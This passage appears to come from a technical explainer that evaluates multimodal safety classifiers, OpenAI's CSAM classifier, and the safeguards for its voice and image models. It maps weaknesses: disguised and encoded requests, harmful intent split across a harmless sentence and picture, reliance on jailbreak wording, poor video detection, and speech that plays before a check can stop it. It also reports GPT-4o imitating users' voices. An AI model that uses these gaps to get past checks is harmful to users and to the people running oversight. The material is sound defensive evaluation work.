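| OmniGuard-7B | Fine-tuned | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
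| Qwen3-Omni-30B, tuned | Fine-tuned | 87.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 |
| OmniGuard-3B | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 96.5 | 97.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Prompted | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, tuned | Fine-tuned | 87.1 | 96.8 | 61.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Prompted | 74.0 | 94.8 | 72.4 | 79.8 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, tuned | Fine-tuned | 79.8 | 98.5 | 64.7 | 79.8 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, tuned | Fine-tuned | 80.5 | 95.7 | 64.6 | 79.2 |
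| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, tuned | Fine-tuned | 87.4 | 96.8 | 55.7 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | Fine-tuned | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Prompted | 47.6 | 99.3 | 95.3 | 76.6 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | Fine-tuned | 81.7 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| MultiGuard | Small classifier | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 59.7 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Prompted | 36.3 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Prompted | 80.3 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 32.3 |

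The two best models are general ones not trained specifically for this task, so a developer should test a prompted model before building anything. How well a prompted model works depends heavily on its size. The best model, MiMo-V2.5, has 311 billion parameters, and running it on every message could be expensive. The much smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B has a respectable safety score only because it flags almost everything, including 93 percent of harmless questions about pictures.

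GuardReasoner-Omni looks much worse on Omni-UBench than in its developers' own tests. The 7B version had an average F1 of 86.4 on prompts in the developers' tests, against 62.8 for Qwen3-Omni-30B. On Omni-UBench, it had a balanced score of 77.7, against 84.9 for Qwen3-Omni-30B. One likely reason is that half of the 24 collections in the developers' prompt tests also supplied training examples, so GuardReasoner-Omni had been trained to apply their rules. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because it also led by a wide margin on a video collection absent from its training data. Omni-UBench also tests ordinary questions, and GuardReasoner-Omni wrongly flags about a quarter of them.

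The fairest comparison of the three designs is among classifiers built on the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Training that model as OmniGuard made it much more reliable but lowered its safety score from 74.0 to 67.1. GuardReasoner-Omni catches more harm than the prompted model but blocks far more harmless questions. MultiGuard catches almost as much harm as GuardReasoner-Omni and lets ordinary questions through, but it is by far the least reliable. Wang and colleagues built this version of MultiGuard and extended it to more modalities, so the original design may do better. None of these classifiers is best on all three scores, so the choice depends on whether a missed harm or a blocked user matters more in the product.

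### Gaps in detection

On a set of requests delivered in different forms, average recall was 0.86 for text, 0.90 for audio, 0.89 for images and 0.42 for video alone. MultiGuard and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B inflate the video average, because they flagged nearly all the harmful videos but also about half of the blank ones. Without those two models, the average is 0.31.

A classifier's high score on a video collection that supplied some of its training examples is weak evidence of how well it will handle new videos. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B had an F1 of 0.97 on SafeWatch and a recall of 1.00 on Video-SafetyBench, and some of its training examples came from each. On the videos alone from Omni-SafetyBench, which it had not trained on, its recall was 0.08, and OmniGuard-7B's recall was 0.26. (The paper's prose swaps these two recall figures.)

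The classifiers' average recall was much higher, at 0.93, when video came with both text and sound. But in Omni-SafetyBench the sound repeats the harmful content of the picture, so the classifiers may have relied on the spoken words. The result therefore isn't evidence that they can detect harmful content from the picture.

The 0.90 for audio has a similar limit, because it mostly measures how well harmful requests are detected in clear speech. On MuTox, a collection of toxic speech, GuardReasoner-Omni's F1 was at most 45, and OmniGuard's was at most 44. Both score far higher when the audio is a written request read aloud.

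The classifiers also often missed requests that combine a harmless sentence with a harmless picture to ask for something harmful. On 150 such requests, average recall was 39 percent. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B caught 73 percent of them, while OmniGuard-7B caught only 8 percent. When the picture was harmful and the sentence was harmless, average recall was 63 percent.

The models also missed many disguised requests, with an average recall of 0.41 for requests in written code and 0.43 for requests encoded in images. Both published sizes of GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard missed nearly all the written codes, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught them all, perhaps because it was better at decoding them.

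### Two diagnostic tests

A classifier can get a good recall score without detecting harmful content. To check for this, Wang and colleagues replaced the content of harmful requests with meaningless content of the same length or size: a repeated placeholder word for text, blank pictures and videos, and silent recordings. If a classifier still flags these requests, it is responding to something other than harmful content.

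The average false-positive rate was 17 percent for text, 26 percent for images, 23 percent for audio and 8 percent for video. A few models produced most of the false positives. OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 flagged almost no harmless inputs, whereas MultiGuard flagged between 55 and 90 percent of them, depending on the modality. MultiGuard also had one of the two highest scores for detecting jailbreaks. Since it lets ordinary questions through, it may have learned to flag anything unfamiliar. That would catch many disguised requests but also block users who send something unusual.

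The other test pairs harmless images, audio and video with wording typical of jailbreaks. The wording is harmless in itself, since it only tells the model to act on whatever the media contains. The average false-positive rate was 46 percent for images, 29 percent for audio and 39 percent for video.

Comparing these results with other parts of the benchmark shows how much some classifiers rely on wording. The table gives the percentage of requests flagged. The harmless pictures in both columns come from the same collection, and the harmful requests come from MM-SafetyBench, one of the sources of the suspicious wording.

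| Model | Harmless picture, ordinary question | Harmless picture, suspicious wording | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 0 | 84 | 100 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, tuned | 0 | 83 | 100 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 21 | 74 | 93 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, tuned | 0 | 47 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 37 | 85 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 1 | 25 | 70 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3 | 3 | 35 |

MultiGuard and the tuned Phi-4-Multimodal have perfect recall on harmful requests, but they also flag more than 80 percent of harmless pictures with similar wording, so the wording accounts for most of their apparent success. OmniGuard-7B avoids these false alarms, but partly because it flags very little. It misses about two thirds of the harmful requests.

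### Fine-tuning and reliability

Wang and colleagues also measured the effects of fine-tuning, using 9,426 examples, about half of them text and the rest images or audio with text. For Qwen3-Omni-30B, the safety score rose from 73.5 to 87.2 and reliability fell from 88.6 to 76.2. For MiniCPM-o-4.5, safety rose from 47.6 to 79.8 and reliability fell from 95.3 to 64.7. They conclude that current training methods fail to improve safety and reliability together.

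The full results are more mixed. Reliability also fell for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, but it rose for Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the two models with the lowest reliability before training. OmniGuard's reliability rose, but its safety fell. The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend on the starting model and the examples.

The training examples may explain the loss. Many harmful pictures came from jailbreak collections with distinctive wording, while the harmless ones came from general question sets. A model could do well in training by learning the wording and making little use of the picture. An obvious remedy would be to add harmless pictures with suspicious wording to the training data and test on different wording.

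The safety gains are also somewhat uncertain because several collections supplied both training and test samples, although no sample was used for both. The two larger fine-tuned models improved their recall on video alone by 0.33 and 0.36 without any video training. These gains may not come entirely from transfer between modalities, because the training data included 200 written requests from Omni-SafetyBench, which also supplied the test videos. Some requests in the videos may have resembled the written ones.

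### OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse images

A single-purpose classifier has a narrower policy, and its developer can concentrate on one kind of evidence. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images, with a model card describing its training and performance (OpenAI, 2026). The classifier estimates whether a previously unknown image is CSAM and gives a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated.

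Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unknown CSAM. OpenAI has used one from the nonprofit Thorn on uploads, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation*.

Few developers could build their own classifier for child sexual abuse material, because the training images are illegal to possess. OpenAI worked with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organization that receives reports of such material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the partnership let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

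Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer user uploads than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive images. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising precision from 10 to 19 percent. This fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The comparison doesn't show how much abuse both tools miss.

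Early users reported results that measure different things and so aren't directly comparable. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at fal confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which measures precision at a strict setting. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children, which is recall for one type of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which also depends on the company's rules for bans.

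The model card also reports results by estimated age, race and sex. The main detection signal caught about 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as high. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble real cases. A lower threshold would catch more of these images but also flag more harmless ones, so OpenAI needs to find the cause and improve the classifier itself.

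Outsiders can't tell whether the other companies' classifiers are any fairer, because those companies don't publish model cards. Omni-UBench can't provide this information either, because it places CSAM in the same category as other sexual content, and a public benchmark could not lawfully distribute real examples. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that published results help users decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers.

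The classifier is free for approved organizations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Developers also have to send each image in a separate request, because OpenAI doesn't support this classifier in the option that returns moderation scores with a model's reply. When the classifier checks inputs, the developer's software must hold each image back from the main model until the result arrives.

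## Launching a real-time voice model

An application can hold back an uploaded image until a classifier has checked it, but a live conversation leaves little time for checks. OpenAI has launched two generations of voice models that take in and produce speech directly. For GPT-4o, whose system card came out in August 2024, OpenAI mostly applied its text safeguards to transcripts. In July 2026, GPT-Live became ChatGPT's default voice model, replacing GPT-4o's successors in Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-Live listens while it speaks, so OpenAI needed checks that could act mid-sentence.

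### Text safeguards applied to speech

For GPT-4o, OpenAI ran its existing moderation classifier on transcripts of both sides of the conversation and blocked the model's speech in certain severe categories. It set a stricter rule for erotic and violent speech, blocking the reply if the transcript of a request contained either, because it thought such speech could be more evocative or harmful than the same words in writing. A developer adding voice should review its text policy as well as its filters, because the same words may need different rules when a model speaks them.

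OpenAI tested whether refusals carried over to audio by converting its text safety tests to speech with its own text-to-speech software and scoring transcripts of the replies. Unsafe replies rose from 5 percent in text to 7 percent in audio, a small increase that fits the results of the independent audio benchmarks. The model avoided unnecessary refusals 81 percent of the time in text and 82 percent in audio.

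These results apply to requests that are read aloud clearly. OpenAI warned that synthetic speech might not represent the intonation, emotional tone, background noise and overlapping voices of real calls. It left out or reworded material that is awkward to read aloud, such as equations and code. When the text-to-speech software mispronounces a request, a tester can mistake that error for the model's.

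A test set converted from text also contains only the harms that someone thought to write down. Suppose a caller who sounds about ten years old asks for a romantic story. The typed request is harmless, so it probably wouldn't appear in a text safety test. Even if it did, reading it in a neutral synthetic voice would remove the childlike voice that makes it concerning.

Transcripts also omit the model's tone of voice, so scoring them can miss harmful output. "I know where you live" could be reassurance from a delivery service or a threat, depending on how the model says it. People or audio classifiers therefore have to judge at least a sample of the recordings.

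OpenAI acknowledged that noise, echo and interruptions could weaken GPT-4o's safety behavior. Developers can test noise and echo with scripted recordings, but testing interruptions requires a live conversation. OpenAI's outside testers began with single exchanges in an internal tool. In the last of four phases, 65 of them held real-time conversations with near-final models through the iPhone app. A developer with a smaller budget can follow the same order, as long as it does some testing in the finished product.

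### Rules and checks for voices

Speech also created risks that OpenAI had no reason to cover in its text policy. GPT-4o could imitate a voice from a short clip, which would help someone commit fraud. In rare cases during testing, it started speaking in the user's voice without being asked.

OpenAI restricted the model to preset voices recorded with actors and used those voices in the training examples. It also built a classifier that compares the output with the approved voice as the model speaks, and ends the conversation if they don't match. In internal tests, the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation, a recall of 1.0. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI said the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

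The precision figures are hard to apply to a real product because OpenAI didn't report how many test conversations contained a wrong voice. If half of them did, a precision of 0.96 would imply a false-positive rate of about 4 percent. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 1,000 contained a wrong voice, about 98 percent of the classifier's flags would be mistakes. The actual test may have had a very different mix, so a developer should measure the false-positive rate on ordinary calls before using such a classifier to end calls.

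Other new rules concern what the model may infer from a voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify a speaker by voice unless the recording gives the name. The model was still trained to identify the source of a famous quotation. OpenAI also trained it to refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence and to answer questions about accent cautiously. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model responded correctly.

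| Behavior | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to identify a speaker by voice | 83 | 98 |
| Identifying a speaker when the rules allow it | 70 | 83 |
| Responding properly to questions about a speaker's traits | 60 | 84 |

Training worked well for the clearest rule, but the model still mishandled about one in six questions about personal traits, perhaps because the rule for those questions requires it to judge which traits a voice can reveal.

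OpenAI built filters to detect and block music in the model's output, and during the limited early release it instructed the model not to sing. Removing a feature for the first few weeks is an easy safeguard when a developer doesn't yet have a reliable check.

GPT-Live also uses preset voices in ChatGPT, with safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI reports that early testers found the model already followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI gives no new precision or recall for a voice classifier, so developers can't use the 2024 figures to judge how well the current system works. Since July 31, 2026, OpenAI has put a SynthID watermark in supported GPT-Live audio, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). A watermark can help people identify the audio later but doesn't stop anyone from hearing it.

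### Checking speech while the model produces it

Advanced Voice Mode waited for the user to stop speaking before it replied, so the system could check the complete request first. GPT-Live processes incoming sound while generating speech, and decides many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause or interrupt, so it may start answering before the user says the word that makes a request harmful.

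Uberti and Malkani also describe a fast path that carries audio between the user and the voice model, while tools and other application work run on a second path that cannot delay the audio. A safety check on the second path would have to catch up with speech already playing.

A model that speaks at 150 words a minute says 2.5 words a second. If a check takes one second to detect a problem and stop the speech, the user hears two or three more words. If it takes two seconds, the user hears five.

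The count starts only when the check has enough of the sentence to detect the harm, and many checks don't run continuously. Suppose a check starts every three seconds and takes one second. If a harmful phrase ends just after one check starts, the next check has to catch it, so up to four seconds can pass before the speech stops. That is enough time for ten more words.

Whether a ten-word delay matters depends on the harm. If the check detects a 400-word set of dangerous instructions after 20 words and stops the speech ten words later, the user has heard less than 8 percent of the instructions. But the user hears all of a private address or a slur before the check can stop it. For harms that short, the developer has to rely on the model's training or on checking the request early enough.

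Delaying the speech would give the check more time. GPT-4o answered in about a third of a second on average, so a two-second buffer would make the wait about seven times as long. The delay would be more disruptive in a full-duplex conversation, because even a quick "mhmm" would arrive two seconds late, perhaps while the user was saying something else.

Repeated checks also produce more false alarms per call. In a ten-minute call with a check every five seconds, the system makes 120 decisions. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly flagging harmless speech, about 11 percent of harmless calls would get at least one false flag. Errors within a call tend to be correlated, which would lower that figure, but an error rate low enough for single messages can still be far too high for calls.

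A graded response reduces the harm from such errors. OpenAI checks inputs and outputs during a GPT-Live conversation. When it detects potentially unsafe content, the system can steer the model toward a safer answer, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show support resources as text. It ends the call only in higher-risk cases. A developer could set a low threshold for steering, which a user may hardly notice, and a much higher one for ending the call.

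OpenAI says it designed the live safeguards to be on par with those for text models, but it hasn't published their recall, false-positive rate or stopping time. *One model talks another one thinks*, an article about the launch, also lists the model's latency among the undisclosed details. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how many harmful words a GPT-Live user would hear. A developer can measure the stopping time in its own product by playing test conversations and timing the gap between the last word of a harmful phrase and silence.

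When a call grows too long for the model's memory, GPT-Live's servers shorten the earlier context and move the call to another copy of the model without an audible break. The shortened context could omit a detail that made a later request suspicious. Testers should therefore repeat some harmful requests after the servers have shortened the context.

### What GPT-Live's safety scores measure

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two new sets of voice tests. The production set comes from real conversations with users who had agreed to share their audio. The synthetic set consists of difficult requests generated from OpenAI's safety policies and converted to speech. The table compares the full-size GPT-Live-1 with the latest version of Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). A score of 1 means every reply was acceptable.

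| Category | Production, AVM | Production, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, AVM | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
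| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The clearest improvement is in handling prompts about illicit behavior. Unacceptable replies fell from 26 to 3 in 100 on production prompts and from 37 to 3 in 100 on synthetic ones. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini improved about as much, from 40 to 6 in 100 on production prompts and from 37 to 3 in 100 on synthetic ones.

#### Selection of the production prompts

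OpenAI built the production set around cases where the old models were not yet giving ideal responses. This is a sensible way to check whether a new model has fixed known problems, but it favors the new model in a comparison.

Suppose two equally safe models receive the same 1,000 requests. Each fails on 50, but only five of those failures overlap. On a test made from the old model's 50 failures, the old model scores 0 and the new one scores 0.90. On a test made from the new model's failures, the scores are reversed, so neither test can show which model is safer overall.

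The real selection was less extreme. AVM would have scored 0 if every prompt had still made it fail, but it scored 0.96 on sexual content and personal data. This may be because its replies varied between attempts, because the latest AVM had improved since OpenAI collected the cases, or because the set included other prompts. We can't calculate how much of the rise from 0.74 to 0.97 comes from selection.

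The production result is good evidence that GPT-Live-1 properly handles most of the illicit requests in this set, including many that had caused problems before. It doesn't show whether the model has new weaknesses elsewhere, and OpenAI says the scores don't reflect safety rates in real usage. To find new weaknesses, a developer would also need conversations sampled regardless of how the old model answered, or a set built around the new model's failures.

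The synthetic set adds some support because it uses different prompts. OpenAI aimed it at areas where it expected its existing models to do badly, which also favors the new model, though less directly than selecting individual failures does. Together, the two results make a real improvement in handling illicit behavior likely, but its size in everyday use is unknown.

#### Differences between the two sets

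GPT-Live-1 improved in all eight synthetic categories, by 7 to 36 points. On production prompts, it improved substantially only in the illicit behavior and self-harm categories. OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts test clear risks, while real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous and may include persistent attempts to steer the model. Training seems to have helped most on prompts where the rule is easiest to recognize.

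OpenAI says the fall in the emotional reliance score, from 0.88 to 0.82, was not statistically significant. Under a standard significance test that treats the two sets of replies as independent, a six-point fall would become significant at around 270 prompts, so this category probably had fewer. The 23-point rise in the illicit behavior score would be significant with a few dozen prompts.

#### Missing comparisons

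Neither set includes the same requests in typed form, so the results don't measure GPT-Live's cross-modal gap. A voice model could be much safer than its predecessor and still be less safe than the text model in the same product. OpenAI compared spoken and typed requests for GPT-4o, and a developer launching a new voice model should do the same.

The GPT-Live results also don't include a rate of unnecessary refusals, so some of the improvement could come from the model declining more harmless requests. Users would probably notice these refusals quickly in conversation.

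It is also unclear how much of the original sound the production test preserves. OpenAI says it removed personal information from the recordings, transcribed them and then generated the model's replies. The model may have received the audio or only the transcripts. For the synthetic set, OpenAI states that the model received audio.

The human testing covered more of the issues specific to voice. Testers tried childlike voices, requests to identify speakers, scams and distorted audio, all with the product's safeguards outside the model switched off. They first tested a version with no safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline, then completed two more rounds as the training improved. OpenAI reports that the fixes were robust but gives no success rates.

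#### GPT-Live-1.1

These scores describe the July models, which OpenAI has since updated. GPT-Live-1.1 reached paying ChatGPT users on October 15, 2026, and outside developers in November, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (2026). It recognizes letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. Both changes could affect safety. For example, the new model may recognize spelled-out harmful requests that the earlier models missed. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for GPT-Live-1.1, which is a better source than the July figures for developers using that model.

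Older voice modes can also remain in use after a launch. GPT-Live didn't support video or screen sharing at first, so ChatGPT kept Standard and Advanced Voice Mode available for those features. Users who chose Advanced Voice Mode got the lower-scoring model. A developer has to maintain safeguards for every version people can still select.

### Safeguards that come with delegation

GPT-Live passes questions that need search, tools or longer reasoning to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking while that model works. Delegation makes the voice product much more capable. *One model talks another one thinks* reports that GPT-Live-1 with high reasoning effort scored 84.2 percent on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions, compared with 45.3 percent for Advanced Voice Mode. A successful jailbreak could therefore be more useful to an attacker than before.

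Because the voice models delegate work to a more capable text model, OpenAI can reuse its text safeguards for the most serious risks. OpenAI concluded that neither GPT-Live model, working alone, could plausibly reach the "High" risk level in its framework for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. For dangerous biological or chemical help, an attacker would need the text model, whose safety training and other safeguards cover the delegated work. On cybersecurity, the voice models can't run code themselves and have little access to tools except through delegation. OpenAI also added monitors that can end a call or make the service worse for people who repeatedly abuse it.

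This protection covers only what the voice model delegates. The text model can't refuse a harmful question that the voice model answers itself. Conversations that cause harm without expert knowledge, such as sexual role-play or encouragement of self-harm, can take place entirely in the voice model, so its own training and the live checks still have to cover them.

Delegation also converts speech to text and back. If the text model receives only the caller's words, it can't take account of a child's voice or someone shouting in the background. When the voice model speaks the answer, it might shorten it and drop a warning. A tester can check for both problems by comparing the original audio, the delegated request and answer, and the final speech from the same exchange.

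OpenAI tested GPT-Live with delegation switched on, which matches how people use the product. But it said it would keep updating the text model behind GPT-Live. Changing the text model can alter the product's safety even if the voice model stays the same, so OpenAI should rerun the delegated tests after each change.

### Voice products built by outside developers

Outside developers can now use GPT-Live and choose the model behind the conversation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or a third-party model as options. If the developer chooses a third-party model, the safeguards built into OpenAI's text models don't cover the work GPT-Live delegates to it. The published GPT-Live scores don't apply to that combination either, so the developer has to test it as a new system.

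Delegation gives the developer a good place for a text filter. In OpenAI's sample code, the application sends the conversation's context to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and receives a written answer before passing it to GPT-Live. The application could check the entire answer then, before the user hears any of it. The voice model can keep the conversation going during the check, so the extra second is much less noticeable than a delay in its speech. The sample also gives Codex read-only access to the files, which limits the damage from a harmful or misheard command.

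For speech that the voice model produces on its own, GPT-Live supplies transcripts of the user's words and the text of its replies. It can also mark the boundaries between turns, so a developer can keep using a filter designed for separate messages. The filter must still either delay the reply or check it after the user has started hearing it.

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, its other voice model for developers, in May 2026. OpenAI runs classifiers that can halt a session, and developers can add their own guardrails with its software kit for building agents. Developers must tell users that they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious.

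GPT-Realtime-2 can speak a short phrase such as "let me check that" before its main answer. OpenAI added this so that users know the model is working on their request, but the phrase could also give a safety check time to run. A five-word phrase takes two seconds at the speaking rate used above. This works only if the application can hold back the main answer until the check finishes.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the classifiers' error rates or how long they take to halt a session. A developer can at least send harmless test requests that should trigger its own guardrails and measure how much speech gets through.

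Testing on real calls before launch can reveal further problems. Uberti and Malkani write that OpenAI sent a small but growing share of live ChatGPT voice sessions to GPT-Live as well as to the existing Advanced Voice Mode. Users heard only Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI used the test mainly to find technical faults, some of which appeared only in long calls or after a reconnection.

A developer could test safety checks in the same way, counting how often they would have interrupted a harmless call. The test would be less informative about the new model's replies, because users would be responding to the old model. For example, it wouldn't show whether users would argue with the new model's refusals or talk over them. To learn that, the developer still needs testers who talk to the new model directly, followed by a limited release with close monitoring.

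## Launching image generation

A voice model has to start speaking almost at once, but people expect to wait several seconds for a picture. The developer can use that time to check the whole picture and withhold it if it breaks the rules. Most requests for pictures arrive as text, so a text filter on the prompt seems an obvious safeguard to reuse. OpenAI's 2026 system cards show how much such a filter catches and how much it leaves for the picture check.

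### The order of the checks

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes the checks that would apply if a user uploaded a photograph of a town's mayor and typed, "Show him being arrested outside this building."

Text classifiers check the prompt before it reaches the image generator. They would probably block an openly sexual or violent request. The arrest request might well pass, because someone could type the same words about a friend in fancy dress.

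A "safety reasoning model" then checks all the text and images going into the generator. This is a multimodal classifier that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies. It receives the photograph as well as the words, so it may be able to work out that the man is a public official. If it finds a violation, the generator doesn't run.

If the request passes, the generator makes the picture, and the safety reasoning model checks it before the user sees it. The safety model no longer has to predict what the generator will do with a vague request, so it can catch a picture that is more violent than the prompt suggested. It can also catch abusive writing in the picture, which matters because Images 2.0 is good at producing dense text.

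OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes two changes. Language models now apply the policy to the prompt, whereas the April card described text classifiers doing this. The system also analyzes uploaded images and prompts together to find malicious edits, which should help with requests like the one about the mayor. Most classifiers in Omni-UBench did badly on such combinations.

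According to the September card, OpenAI also used classifiers to reduce explicit material in the training data, including sexual content involving minors. A generator trained on less of this material should be worse at producing it, though OpenAI doesn't report how much worse.

### How much each check caught

For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce images that violate its policies, and generated 3,112 images from them in the standard "instant" mode. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and the consensus was that 685 images (22.0 percent) violated the policies. OpenAI then counted how many of the 685 each check would have stopped.

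The table groups the violating images by the check that caught them. It also covers thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools such as web search before producing an image.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
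| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In instant mode, the prompt check caught 529 of the 685 violating images, a recall of 77.2 percent. That is respectable for a filter that never receives the image, but a developer who relied on it alone would have shown users the other 156. The image check caught 598 and missed 87. Together, the two checks caught 658 and missed 27.

It is worth asking whether the two checks tend to fail on the same images. The prompt check missed 22.8 percent of the violating images and the image check missed 12.7 percent. If their failures were unrelated, the number that both missed would be about:

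685 × 0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 20

The actual number was 27, about a third more than expected. Some images, such as borderline political satire, are presumably hard for any check. But chance alone might plausibly produce up to about seven extra images, so this is only weak evidence of a shared weakness.

The image check caught 129 (83 percent) of the 156 violating images whose prompts had passed. It caught 89 percent of the images whose prompts had failed, so a harmless-looking prompt made little difference. Several text filters in a row can't offer this kind of protection.

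The prompt check is still worth keeping, since it caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed. A prompt can contain information that the picture doesn't. For example, a fabricated photograph of a private person looks like a photograph of any stranger, but the prompt may include the person's name. Refusing at the prompt also saves the computing power needed to generate a picture that nobody will see.

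### Fewer violating images, but harder ones

Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect more. Of 6,944 images, 464 (6.7 percent) broke the rules. OpenAI attributes the low rate to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

The share of violating images caught, however, fell from 77.2 to 47.8 percent for the prompt check, from 87.3 to 76.9 percent for the image check, and from 96.1 to 87.5 percent for the two together. The two checks' failures were almost unrelated this time, since 58 images got past both checks and about 56 would be expected to by chance.

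OpenAI doesn't explain the fall in recall, but selection probably accounts for much of it. The thinking model most easily recognizes blatant requests, which are also the ones the checks catch. Once it has made those safe, the remaining violating images come mostly from subtle requests. The prompt check's recall fell the most, which fits this explanation, because that check has to find harm in words the thinking model has already accepted. Thinking mode may also add details from its own reasoning or from the web that weren't in the user's prompt.

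Scaled down to 3,112 images for comparison with instant mode, the thinking-mode results would include about 208 violating images, of which the checks would catch 182 and miss 26. In instant mode, the checks caught 658 and missed 27. Thinking mode therefore produced about 476 fewer violating images that the checks would have caught, but only about one fewer that they would have missed. The share of test images that would reach a user was nearly the same in both modes, at 0.84 percent in thinking mode and 0.87 percent in instant mode.

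A developer who estimated the benefit of each safeguard separately would badly underestimate how many violating images get through. If 6.7 percent of images break the rules and the checks miss 3.9 percent of those, as they did in instant mode, about 0.26 percent of all images should get through. The actual rate in thinking mode was more than three times as high. Checks need retesting whenever the generator's training changes, even if the checks themselves stay the same.

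The training still has value. If the checks failed, prompts like these would produce a violating image 22 percent of the time in instant mode and 6.7 percent in thinking mode. Someone with a borderline request is also more likely to get a usable image than a refusal.

The number of thinking-mode images isn't a whole multiple of 3,112, so some prompts probably contributed more images than others. OpenAI pooled all the runs, so the 58 missed images could have come from 58 different prompts or from a dozen that worked repeatedly. The second case would be more worrying, because an attacker who found one of those prompts could reuse it. A developer who repeats prompts should report how many different prompts produced missed images.

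### Wrongly blocked pictures and missed violations

OpenAI reports that Images 2.0 output was 99.1 percent safe in instant mode and 99.2 percent safe in thinking mode. An image counts as safe if the grader found no violation or if a check caught it. Even without checks, instant mode would have scored 78 percent, because most prompts did not produce a violating image.

By this measure, a system that blocked every picture would score 100 percent. The card doesn't report how many of the 2,427 harmless images in instant mode the checks would have blocked, or how often they block ordinary requests. The second figure matters because people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the checks wrongly blocked one harmless picture in 1,000, they would block about 4 million a week.

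A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *API Issue*, describes a block that looks mistaken. The developer had set moderation to "low" and asked for a surreal picture of two women in goth makeup and leotards hosting an aerobics show. The request was refused with an error message that listed the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual", so the prompt had evidently passed and the check on the finished picture had blocked it. The picture may have been more revealing than the prompt, so we can't be sure the block was wrong. Developers who record the stage and category of every block can see which check causes most of the complaints.

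The grader can also wrongly accept a violating image. That image is then left out of the 685, so measured recall doesn't fall if the checks miss it. This would overstate recall if the grader and the safety reasoning model have similar weaknesses, which is plausible when both are AI models applying the same policy. OpenAI doesn't report how often people agreed with the grader. A developer running a similar test should have people label some of the images the grader accepted and some it rejected.

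A fixed set of prompts also can't include tricks that people discover later. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard reported getting sexualized and violent pictures from ChatGPT with a harmless-looking prompt, and OpenAI said it had acted on the findings, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026).

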